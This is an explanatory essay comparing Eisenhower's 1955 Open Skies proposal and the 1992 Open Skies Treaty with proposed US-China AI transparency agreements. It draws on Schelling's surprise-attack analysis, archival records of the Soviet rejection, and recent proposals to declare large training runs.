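# Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty as models for AI transparency

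## Fear of surprise and the idea of mutual observation

Open Skies is the name of two schemes for letting rival states fly over each other's territory and photograph what is there. The American president Dwight Eisenhower proposed the first to the Soviet Union in 1955. The states of the American-led NATO alliance and the former Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the second, a treaty, in 1992. The hope was that governments able to see their rivals' forces would be less afraid of a sudden attack and so less tempted to launch one. Neither scheme required anyone to give up weapons. A few writers have since asked whether countries competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could use the same idea, because they too worry about what a rival may be preparing out of sight.

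The Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's offer in 1955. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government was more receptive. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* (2017), Russia, 21 other European states and the two North American members of NATO signed the treaty on 24 March 1992 at a meeting in Helsinki. It did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would also withdraw, and did so by the end of that year.

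### Schelling's argument

The standard analysis of the fear behind both schemes comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s. His paper for the research institute RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), asks whether two sides that both prefer peace could still reason their way into war. The paper, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reprinted in Schelling, 1980), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

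Schelling put numbers on the problem. These are the payoffs to one side; the rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| We strike | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so either would strike only out of fear that the other will. Let p be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5p. Striking is worth (1 − p) × 0.5, or 0.5 − 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and waiting is better when p is lower.

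Suppose a government picks up odd radio traffic around its rival's bomber bases and puts p at 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so it strikes and starts a war it never wanted. Suppose instead that fresh photographs show the bombers on the ground with no fuel trucks near them, and the government's estimate falls to 0.2. Waiting is now worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so it waits, even though neither side has disarmed or come to like the other any better.

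Observation can also discourage a first strike by making surprise less likely, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the rival. Suppose an attack catches the other side unprepared only with probability Q, and otherwise gains nothing. The reward for striking first shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5Q, the loss from a rival's strike shrinks to match, and waiting is better as long as p is below 1 − 0.5Q. If Q is 0.4, that limit is 0.8, so the nervous government that puts p at 0.6 now waits.

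Schelling concluded from this that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise an enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business without it. This explains why a state might want a rival to watch it, which is otherwise the puzzling half of any Open Skies arrangement.

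Schelling's result is narrower than the popular argument that fear feeds on fear until somebody shoots. If two calculating players both know the basic odds, their fear does not spiral. Either the odds are bad enough to make one of them attack at once, or both hold still. Fear does spiral when the players are nervous, because each sign of fright on one side raises the chance that the other will shoot. Schelling thought this could also happen between calculating players who rely on an imperfect warning system. An observation scheme is also a warning system, and one that raised frequent false alarms could leave both sides worse off than having no scheme.

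Schelling also had doubts about Open Skies. Within a few years of Eisenhower's offer, he considered photographs of force movements obsolete as a source of warning, because missiles had cut the time between the first preparations and the explosion, and submarines would not stay where they were photographed. He wrote that inspection without limits on the forces themselves might have very poor prospects. He also saw that information that warns one side can help the other side aim. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) imagined a satellite that looks like a friendly warning device one year and a targeting aid the next. He was more encouraging about cooperation between rivals, because their common interest in avoiding an accidental war does not depend on trust. He suspected that two governments would reach an understanding more easily if they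 openly admitted that they distrusted each other.

### Five ways to learn about a bomber base

People use several words loosely for finding out what a rival is doing. Suppose country B has a base with 40 bombers, and its rival, country A, wants to know about them.

If state B lets state A's aircraft fly over and photograph a bomber base, that is observation. A is not checking compliance, because B has promised nothing about its bombers. If a treaty limits B to 40 bombers at the base and A's inspectors come to count them, that is verification, because they are checking whether B has kept its promise. If B telephones A a week before an exercise to say that 30 of the bombers will take off on Tuesday, that is a confidence-building measure, which makes B's conduct easier to predict without changing the size of its forces. A's own satellite passing overhead is part of its national technical means,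 the monitoring tools a state runs without the other side's help. If A pays a mechanic at the base for the maintenance schedule, that is espionage, which B has not agreed to and will punish if it can.

The five headings overlap somewhat. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American security think tank CNAS, counts inspections and observers among confidence-building measures, and on that reading the overflight falls under two of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Open Skies flights also gave members an additional way to verify other arms control agreements. States have combined the methods differently from treaty to treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that Washington and Moscow monitored compliance with some of their nuclear treaties using only satellites (and presumably spies), while under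 others they also declared the numbers and locations of their weapons and sent inspectors to check.

### What a surprise in AI would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work that produces them. Developers make such a system in a training run, a long computation that produces a model from data, usually on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute, and it is measured in chips, time or number of operations. The trained model consists of numbers called model weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also depend on algorithmic insights, methods that make training or running AI more effective. Some of these are short enough for a researcher to remember and take to another employer.

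Aerial photography has an obvious equivalent for observing the buildings that hold AI chips. The equivalent for model weights is much weaker because they fit on ordinary storage devices, and there is none for ideas in people's heads.

A surprise in AI would be a rival acquiring a capability that others had not expected and had no time to prepare for, such as the ability to break into another country's networks on a large scale. The rival might have trained the system in a secret data centre, or found an insight that let familiar chips do far more than outsiders had assumed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, argues that advanced AI could threaten a state's security, its sovereignty and the survival of its regime. Its remedy includes reassurance that there are no secret chip clusters or hidden training runs. *AI Governance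 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further, raising the possibility of tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

Schelling distinguished between how well an inspection system catches a guilty party that is hiding the truth and how well it lets an innocent party prove its innocence. A country with no secret project may gain a good deal from a system that does only the second well.

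It is less clear what striking first would mean with AI. It could mean sabotaging a rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, which might arise without any agreement, and argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical to it. Fortune (2025) reported on a paper in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors proposed a related concept called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and warned against a race for dominance. A more ordinary possibility is haste. CNAS describes how armed forces might cut short the testing of AI systems because they fear that others will field theirs first, and so bring about the race they feared. This resembles a slower version of the burglar problem, in that neither side wants an unreliable system but each builds one because of what it expects the other to do.

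The parallel fails if a government values winning above mutual restraint. If the reward for a successful first strike rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the loss from suffering one becomes −1.5, striking beats waiting at every value of p. Photographs that prove the rival's peaceful intentions then don't remove the reason to strike, and may show that a strike would succeed. Schelling allowed for this case as well. If observation halves the chance of a successful surprise, the expected reward falls to 0.75, and waiting is again the better choice as long as p is below 0.25. For AI, this means that rivals would have to notice a sprint early enough to respond; reassurance about motives would not be enough. Whether a decisive lead in AI is worth that much to a government is probably the biggest unknown in the comparison.

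### Who has compared AI with Open Skies

The comparison has been made before, but not in depth. CNAS mentions the Open Skies Treaty in passing, alongside a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, as a case in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid miscalculation, although the Soviet Union had dissolved three months before the treaty was signed. When CNAS turns to designing measures for AI, it develops the naval agreement at length as a model for rules on how autonomous ships and aircraft interact.

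*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), in a short passage headed "Open sky revival for AI systems", describes the treaty as a form of soft enforcement that could give countries a more accurate picture of each other's AI, but acknowledges that policy specialists have criticized it considerably. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) goes further and proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states could inspect the capabilities of each other's foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. These capabilities are harder to observe than bombers, because aircraft on a runway can be counted from a photograph, while finding out what a model can do generally requires someone to grant access for testing.

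Other proposals share this purpose but draw on different precedents. In AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*, Schmidt suggests a treaty on "AI surprises" and likens it to notifying other countries before a missile test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more detailed version for the United States and China. The two countries would tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed size and exchange confidential disclosures every year on their most consequential systems. The disclosures would include the locations and capacities of data centres but not weights or algorithms. The stated aim is to keep either country from mistaking rapid progress for a sign of imminent aggression, which closely matches the problem Schelling described.

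More detailed studies of how treaties work have mostly examined agreements other than Open Skies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security arrangements for lessons about AI, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, but not Open Skies. Baker worked from nuclear arms control. The detailed comparison of Open Skies provisions with AI in the sections below is therefore mostly new, and specialists have scrutinized it less than the nuclear comparison.

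### Where international talks stand in late 2026

The most prominent current effort is led by Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, in 2027. In September 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use the post to make Britain the honest broker of a global agreement on AI. On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

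The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law.

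In early December 2026 the compact is still a proposal. The main difficulty, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), is that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has suggested a global body that would involve both countries. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, the United States would lead in shaping it, and China would be a member so that the two largest AI industries keep talking.

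The British plan has less in common with Open Skies than its language of openness might suggest. Its second and third guardrails cover what developers disclose to governments, the public and independent experts. Eisenhower's offer would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air, but none of the plan's four guardrails gives a government the right to observe a rival country's developers directly.

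## Observation without disarmament: the 1955 offer and its rejection

Eisenhower made his offer in Geneva on 21 July 1955, at a summit of the American, Soviet, British and French leaders. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air without requiring either to give up any weapons. Soviet leaders objected within hours, and the two governments argued about it for the next five years. Most of their arguments apply in some form to an agreement that would give rivals warning of each other's AI projects without limiting those projects.

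### How the offer came about

The idea came from a meeting of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, had called the meeting to develop possible U.S. proposals for the summit. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the aerial plan to one of the experts, Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had heard others discuss it at an arms control session. The panel believed the United States was ahead in most areas of military capability and could lose that advantage within five years. It wanted a proposal to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If the Soviets rejected a demanding inspection scheme, the United States could start spending heavily to keep its lead.

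The panel reported on 10 June. It recommended that the two countries inspect each other's military installations, with no limits on arms until they had learned how well inspection worked. It also recommended a convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. In an internal memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955) complained that "unrealistic proposals" cancelled out most of the report's good points.

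John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was also unhappy. On 12 July Rockefeller left him a booklet meant for the president, titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles (1955) wrote in *Memorandum of a Conversation* that many of its suggestions went against State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that he did not care to be secretary of state under a president who took his foreign policy advice from somebody else. Rockefeller answered that he would give up his own job if there was no real role in it. Dulles also had doubts about the aerial plan. According to Boulden, he worried that the United States would propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later.

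Rockefeller spent the first days of the summit in Paris, where he won over the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy secretary of defense. The Paris group telegraphed its recommendation to Eisenhower on 19 July and joined him in Geneva the next day. Dulles gave way that evening, attracted by the plan's "drama and substance" and its lack of any risk to the United States. According to an editors' note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, those present agreed to keep the plan secret from the rest of the American delegation and from the British and French.

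Eisenhower had already raised part of the idea over lunch on 20 July with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, whom he had known since they worked together in occupied Berlin. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Luncheon* (1955), Eisenhower conceded that either country could hide 500 atomic bombs from any inspector, but argued that airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories were too big to hide. He asked whether inspecting them would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said that it would be entirely possible and that he agreed in principle, although his main concern was reducing forces. Eisenhower therefore had some reason to expect that the Soviets would consider his proposal the next day.

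### What Eisenhower offered

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments. Each would then provide facilities from which the other could photograph whatever it chose and take the pictures home to study. Eisenhower mentioned no limits on the number of flights, the cameras used or the areas photographed. He wanted the arrangement to start immediately and called it "but a beginning".

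On 29 August, the American delegation submitted a fuller plan to a United Nations subcommittee on disarmament, whose members were the four summit powers and Canada. As Boulden describes the plan, the blueprints would list the strength, command structure and location of all major land, sea and air units, along with every military plant and installation. The two countries would exchange the same type of information at the same time, so that neither could collect the other's secrets and then stop. Observers would check the lists on the spot. Each country would take photographs from its own aircraft with its own equipment, enter and leave at agreed points, and carry a representative of the host country on every flight. The plan also included a Soviet proposal of 10 May for ground posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, where observers would watch for troops massing. It did not cover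 the designs of nuclear weapons.

Meanwhile the United States was preparing to take the photographs without permission. A secret panel on surprise attack had recommended the U-2, an aircraft that could cross the Soviet Union at very high altitude, and Eisenhower approved it in November 1954. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) dates its first flight to August 1955, between the Geneva speech and the detailed plan. Only a few officials knew about the aircraft. The United States would soon be able to photograph Soviet territory whether or not Moscow accepted the offer, though only acceptance would make the flights legal.

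### The first reaction

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session. Eisenhower remembered him saying that the proposal seemed to have real merit, but the American telegram on the session records only general remarks by him about the leaders' frank statements. At the buffet afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. From then on, Eisenhower tried to persuade Khrushchev instead.

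Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would merely help both countries' intelligence services complete the fragmentary information they already had, and that it would leave armaments as they were or even let them grow. Zhukov said that, as a military man, he agreed.

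### Was the offer sincere?

Khrushchev called the offer propaganda, and a fair amount of evidence supports him. Rockefeller's booklet was about psychological strategy, and drama helped change Dulles's mind. Later in 1955 the United States held an exhibition in New York to show the public how the system would work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), which favors American airpower, describes this publicity as intended to put the greatest possible moral pressure on Moscow.

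According to the magazine, the United States had proposed in 1952 to limit American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, confident that the Communists would refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the figure in May 1955. American officials then realised that they would have to abandon their overseas bases or cut them to skeleton forces, and they shelved the proposal.

Private records suggest that Eisenhower meant the offer seriously. A week after the speech, he reported to the National Security Council, his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him saying that Khrushchev had complained, in front of a group, about people who make proposals knowing that others will reject them. Eisenhower had looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my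 proposal." He suggested to the council that the United States accept some of the Soviet inspection ideas if necessary. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a stunt. He also argued against a senator's scenario in which hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropped nuclear bombs on America during their "peaceful" flights.

An official who only wanted a refusal would have had little reason to say such things in a top-secret meeting, or to make the offer easier to accept, as Eisenhower did in October. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), he said that the United States could also accept the Soviet ground posts and that his own plan was not a cure-all.

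Eisenhower probably made the offer sincerely, while the Quantico panel meant it as a test and other officials liked the publicity. These motives are compatible, since a test only works if the tester is prepared to accept a yes. Given what happened to the manpower ceilings, it is less certain that Washington would have kept its word once Soviet aircraft were flying over American bomber bases. Moscow had no good way to judge this from the offer itself, because the Americans would lose nothing from a refusal and so could have made the same speech insincerely.

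### Eisenhower's argument

Eisenhower started from the claim that no disarmament agreement is reliable unless inspection covers every part of it. That is hard to dispute when governments are this suspicious of each other, but it means that a state unwilling to admit inspectors can hold up the rest of the agreement.

He then admitted that American scientists had found no inspection method that could make certain all nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and he didn't think anyone else had either. If he was right, the ban on the bomb that the Soviet Union wanted would have rested on trust.

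Eisenhower had told Zhukov that bombers and airfields were too big to conceal. Dulles argued at the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain to escape retaliation, which required surprise. If both sides could see preparations for an attack, neither would have a reason to launch one. This was a good argument about the bombers of 1955, but it weakened each year as missiles and submarines replaced them, which was Schelling's complaint about the scheme.

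So far the argument supports observation for its own sake, without any disarmament. Eisenhower also predicted that observation would calm both countries and so make disarmament easier. He may have been right, but he could not promise it. The Pentagon, the State Department and the office of Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, could not agree on what reductions should follow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. American officials called the plan a gateway to disarmament, and the Russians reasonably asked what disarmament it would lead to.

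### The Soviet objections

Khrushchev's point about intelligence was correct. At the buffet Eisenhower told Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure people. It would, but the photographs could still be used if war came. By August 1957 the Soviet government was saying that the Americans wanted to locate its main industrial and communications centres to prepare an attack. American officials did count the intelligence as a benefit. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) statement on the intelligence value of inspection agreements was attached to a 1958 government report on surprise attack, held by the National Security Archive (1958). This does not show that the Soviet Union would have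 lost by the deal, since it would have received photographs too.

The complaint that the plan reduced no arms was also accurate, and it did the most political damage. In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that aerial photography could be used in the final stage of disarmament, when states were abolishing nuclear weapons. Both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce abolition, so that stage would never have come. Britain and France were uneasy too, because they had spent years in the subcommittee narrowing the gap with Moscow on actual reductions, which their voters wanted. Canada's representative, Paul Martin, sided with Eisenhower, saying that a partial answer was better than none.

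Whether Martin was right depends on whether one fears surprise attack or the weapons themselves. Observing ten thousand bombers makes a surprise attack with them less likely, but they cost as much to maintain and would do as much damage if a war started for some other reason. The Soviet leaders had suggested ground posts to warn of attack, so they must have seen some value in warning, but they wanted something in return for it.

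Bulganin raised two more objections in a speech on 4 August. One was that the offer covered only American and Soviet territory, not bases in other countries. This was a real gap. Zhukov had complained at lunch about NATO officers who talked of annihilating the Soviet Union from bases near its borders, and photographs of American territory would have shown him little about those bases. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Americans extended the plan to all overseas bases later that month. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers* (1956), Eisenhower said that he expected the system to cover both countries' forces abroad, if the host nations agreed. Moscow was still making the same complaint in 1957.

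Bulganin also objected that anything could be hidden in two such vast countries. Eisenhower had already conceded that bombs could be hidden, but the claim was much less plausible for airfields. According to the magazine, enough trained photo interpreters could cope with the size of the area. The French delegate Jules Moch gave the objection some support in 1956, when he said that aircraft would not detect properly camouflaged rocket launchers.

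Soviet leaders called the photographs both useless and dangerously useful, and the two complaints can both be true. Aerial photographs would have helped an observer choose targets, because they would have shown factories, railways and cities, which stay where they are. But they might have missed a camouflaged launcher, and so failed to warn the observer of an attack.

### Who gains when both sides open up

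Air & Space Forces Magazine explained the refusal more simply, by saying that the Soviets had less to gain from equal access. Anyone could photograph 99 percent of American territory by hiring a private aeroplane, and the magazine said the Russians had certainly done so. The Americans had only scattered pictures of the Soviet Union, because aircraft that flew far past the border risked being shot down and balloons with cameras drifted with the wind.

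Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and the Soviet Union each have 100 important military sites, and that the Soviets already know of 90 American sites while the Americans know of 30 Soviet ones. If both countries open up completely, the Soviets discover 10 more sites and the Americans discover 70. The gains are unequal even if both sides have equal rights to fly, because the Soviets knew more beforehand.

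If the Quantico panel was right that the United States was ahead, secrecy also helped Moscow hide its weakness. The magazine suggests that the photographs would have shown the Soviet forced labour camps in embarrassing detail.

The Soviet Union would have lost more secrets than the United States, but it would not necessarily have lost more overall. Hall describes American leaders who had few hard facts about Soviet forces and acted on their impression that the Soviet Union increasingly intended to expand. Soviet secrecy probably encouraged the American build-up that the Soviet Union then had to match, and Zhukov admitted to Eisenhower that armaments burdened the Soviet economy. Photographs showing fewer bombers than Washington feared might have slowed that build-up, but they would also have shown American leaders that they could win a war. Soviet leaders seem to have worried more about revealing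 this weakness, which is understandable given that they expected the worst of the Americans.

According to the magazine, Moscow would discuss aerial observation once Washington settled on a level of forces. Moscow wanted 1.5 million men, a figure Washington had once proposed itself, but the United States offered 2.5 million. The magazine blamed American salesmanship for the steep Soviet demand, suggesting that the government had shown too plainly how much it wanted a deal.

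### Smaller zones, 1956 to 1960

In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with the Soviet bloc voting against, to urge further disarmament talks with special emphasis on Open Skies. In early 1956 the United States suggested testing the method in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations. That summer Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, said that photographic flights had nothing to do with disarmament. The United States then stopped insisting on observation as a precondition and instead called it an integral part of disarmament, but Gromyko did not reply directly.

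The Soviet position first shifted significantly on 17 November 1956, just after the Soviet invasion of Hungary, when Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that his government would consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. In April 1957 the Americans proposed a different European zone and another covering Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. The Soviet reply accepted both zones in principle but proposed different boundaries. For a few weeks the two governments argued about where to observe rather than whether to. They could not agree, partly because equal areas did not contain equal numbers of military sites, and partly because the United States did not want a zone that treated the division of Germany as permanent.

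In August 1957 the Western governments offered to open to inspection either the whole of the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada, or everything north of the Arctic Circle in those countries, Norway and Denmark. Either option also required Moscow to accept an inspection zone in Europe, and both were tied to a first stage of disarmament. The Soviet Union called the offer a trick and said that flights over the barren Arctic would reveal nothing useful. That claim was hard to reconcile with its complaint the next spring about American bombers flying over the Arctic towards its territory. The United States responded by proposing an Arctic inspection zone to the UN Security Council. Ten of the eleven members voted for it on 2 May 1958, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

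The last attempt was a technical conference on surprise attack, which ten countries attended from 10 November to 18 December 1958. Kistiakowsky had warned in *Letter From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that preparing for the talks would be complex and difficult and that the government had very little time. The American delegates proposed aerial surveys and ground inspectors to monitor long-range bombers. Moscow had agreed to attend on the understanding that any measures would be combined with definite steps towards disarmament. The two sides still disagreed, as they had at Geneva in 1955, about observation without disarmament, and the conference ended without an agreement.

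By then the U-2 had been photographing the Soviet Union for more than two years. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. In August an American satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory. The United States could now see much of what Eisenhower had wanted to see, and it no longer needed Soviet permission.

### An AI agreement that warns but caps nothing

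In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes what a comparable bargain between the United States and China might look like. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on chips covered by the agreement. Runs above that size would be legal only if declared and monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare selected records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

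Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and an American company declares a planned run five times that size. China learns that a large run is coming and can begin to strengthen its networks or speed up its own work. Nobody can order the company to stop the run or make it smaller. Starting the run without declaring it would be a violation.

The difference from Eisenhower's speech is that Daley's monitors would be checking a promise not to train in secret. Eisenhower asked for no promise about conduct, so there would have been nothing to verify with his photographs. Daley's scheme is closer to the August 1955 plan, in which each side would hand over lists for the other to check.

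Anyone who wants AI development to slow down can make the Soviet complaint about an AI transparency agreement, because it would leave both countries free to build whatever they liked. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that Chinese diplomats have floated a pause in AI development. If the danger lies in the system a training run produces, declaring the run does not make it safer. The agreement would help only with dangers that come from surprise, such as a panicked response to a rival's sudden advance.

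### Would the country in the lead join?

Daley gives three conditions under which both countries would want such a bargain. Both must expect development to continue, neither can expect a small temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must cost more than concealment is worth. If a government believes that a large enough lead would be decisive, warning its rival would give up part of the advantage it is racing for. A country that is behind might welcome the warning, but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

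A rough calculation illustrates his conditions. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will surprise it, and that an emergency response would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from surprise is then 30. Suppose also that a permanent lead would be worth 400 and is possible only with secrecy. If the government thinks it has a 5 percent chance of gaining that lead, secrecy is worth 20 and the agreement is the better choice. At 20 percent, secrecy is worth 80 and the government stays out. The break-even point is 7.5 percent. These figures are made up, but they show how a fairly modest belief in a decisive lead can be enough to keep a country out of an agreement.

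American leaders talk as though their figure is high. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". The Economist quotes his treasury secretary saying something similar, and finds that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. If both sides mean what they say, China comes closer to meeting Daley's conditions than the United States does. But Trump may be exaggerating, since a president asking for money and electricity for data centres has reasons to describe the stakes as total.

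The 1955 case seems to contradict Daley, because the leading country made the offer and the country behind refused it. This is probably because the United States was ahead in weapons but behind in information. It had little to lose from Soviet photographs, since a picture of a bomber doesn't show how to build one. In AI, the leader's advantage is partly knowledge, and monitors who get close enough to check a training run might learn something about how to do one. Today's leader therefore has a reason to refuse that Eisenhower did not have.

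It is also harder to say which country is the closed society. Chinese developers mostly publish their model weights, so American researchers can download and study them. The American company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding security vulnerabilities. The positions on chips are closer to those of 1955. American companies announce their data centres to investors, while some Chinese organisations have sought restricted American chips through intermediaries or cloud services. Each country might therefore gain most from observing something different, which would make a trade look more promising than it did when nearly all the secrets were on one side.

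### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would reject even this limited bargain. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese ones don't. They argue that China also favours it because it is behind in models and hardware, and so gains if everyone else slows down.

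They think verification is close to impossible in any case, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to break agreements, as Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements. They would rather the United States use its hold on advanced chips and chipmaking machines to deny AI to its adversaries, and develop its own as fast as possible. According to their closing note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, which contains much of the argument about verification.

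The objection about slowing down has little force against an agreement that slows nobody, but the objection about cheating still has some. If American companies declare every large run and Chinese ones hide theirs, Washington gives up information and is falsely reassured. It still loses less than it would under a cap, because it can keep building at full speed and using its own satellites and spies to look for what China left out.

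Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot read a model's purpose from the hardware it runs on. Under Daley's agreement, inspectors would look for large training runs, which are much easier to find because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, though inspectors would learn less from finding them. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how smugglers and cloud services get around American export controls today, and count this as evidence against arms control. But their own policy also depends on knowing where the chips are, so this evasion is equally evidence that their policy would fail.

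Their history can also be read differently. By their account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so observation worked and the response failed. They also cite Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology and, they say, sometimes helped countries towards a bomb. An agreement to declare training runs, by contrast, would not hand over chips or designs, although monitors might leak designs.

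The remaining disagreement is over how to use a temporary lead. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American lead in key technologies will last another five to ten years, and conclude that the United States should use that time to get further ahead. The Quantico panel expected the lead of its own day to shrink within five years and thought it was a good time to make an offer, with an arms build-up as the fallback. A temporary lead can justify either course, depending on whether one expects to turn it into something permanent before it ends.

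### Chinese suspicion

The Economist reports a worry in China that American laboratories use safety to control the technology, and that exchanging safety data is a ruse for stealing Chinese secrets. This is close to what Khrushchev said at the buffet. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. The "unequal treaties" that foreign states imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that could lock the country into second place.

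When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to talk about AI, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent diplomats who, according to people familiar with the talks, would not discuss safety until Washington lifted its export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and advises the United States not to trade chips for safety commitments. In 1955, Moscow had also asked for something in return for openness, and the Americans thought it was too much to give.

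Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps to build AI. The Economist describes a less demanding arrangement, in which both countries would adopt the same tests for dangerous behaviour and keep the results to themselves. That would give away few secrets, but it would provide no warning, because neither country would learn what the other had found. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. An agreement of Daley's kind could include the warning signs, but adding the brakes would make it a limit on development.

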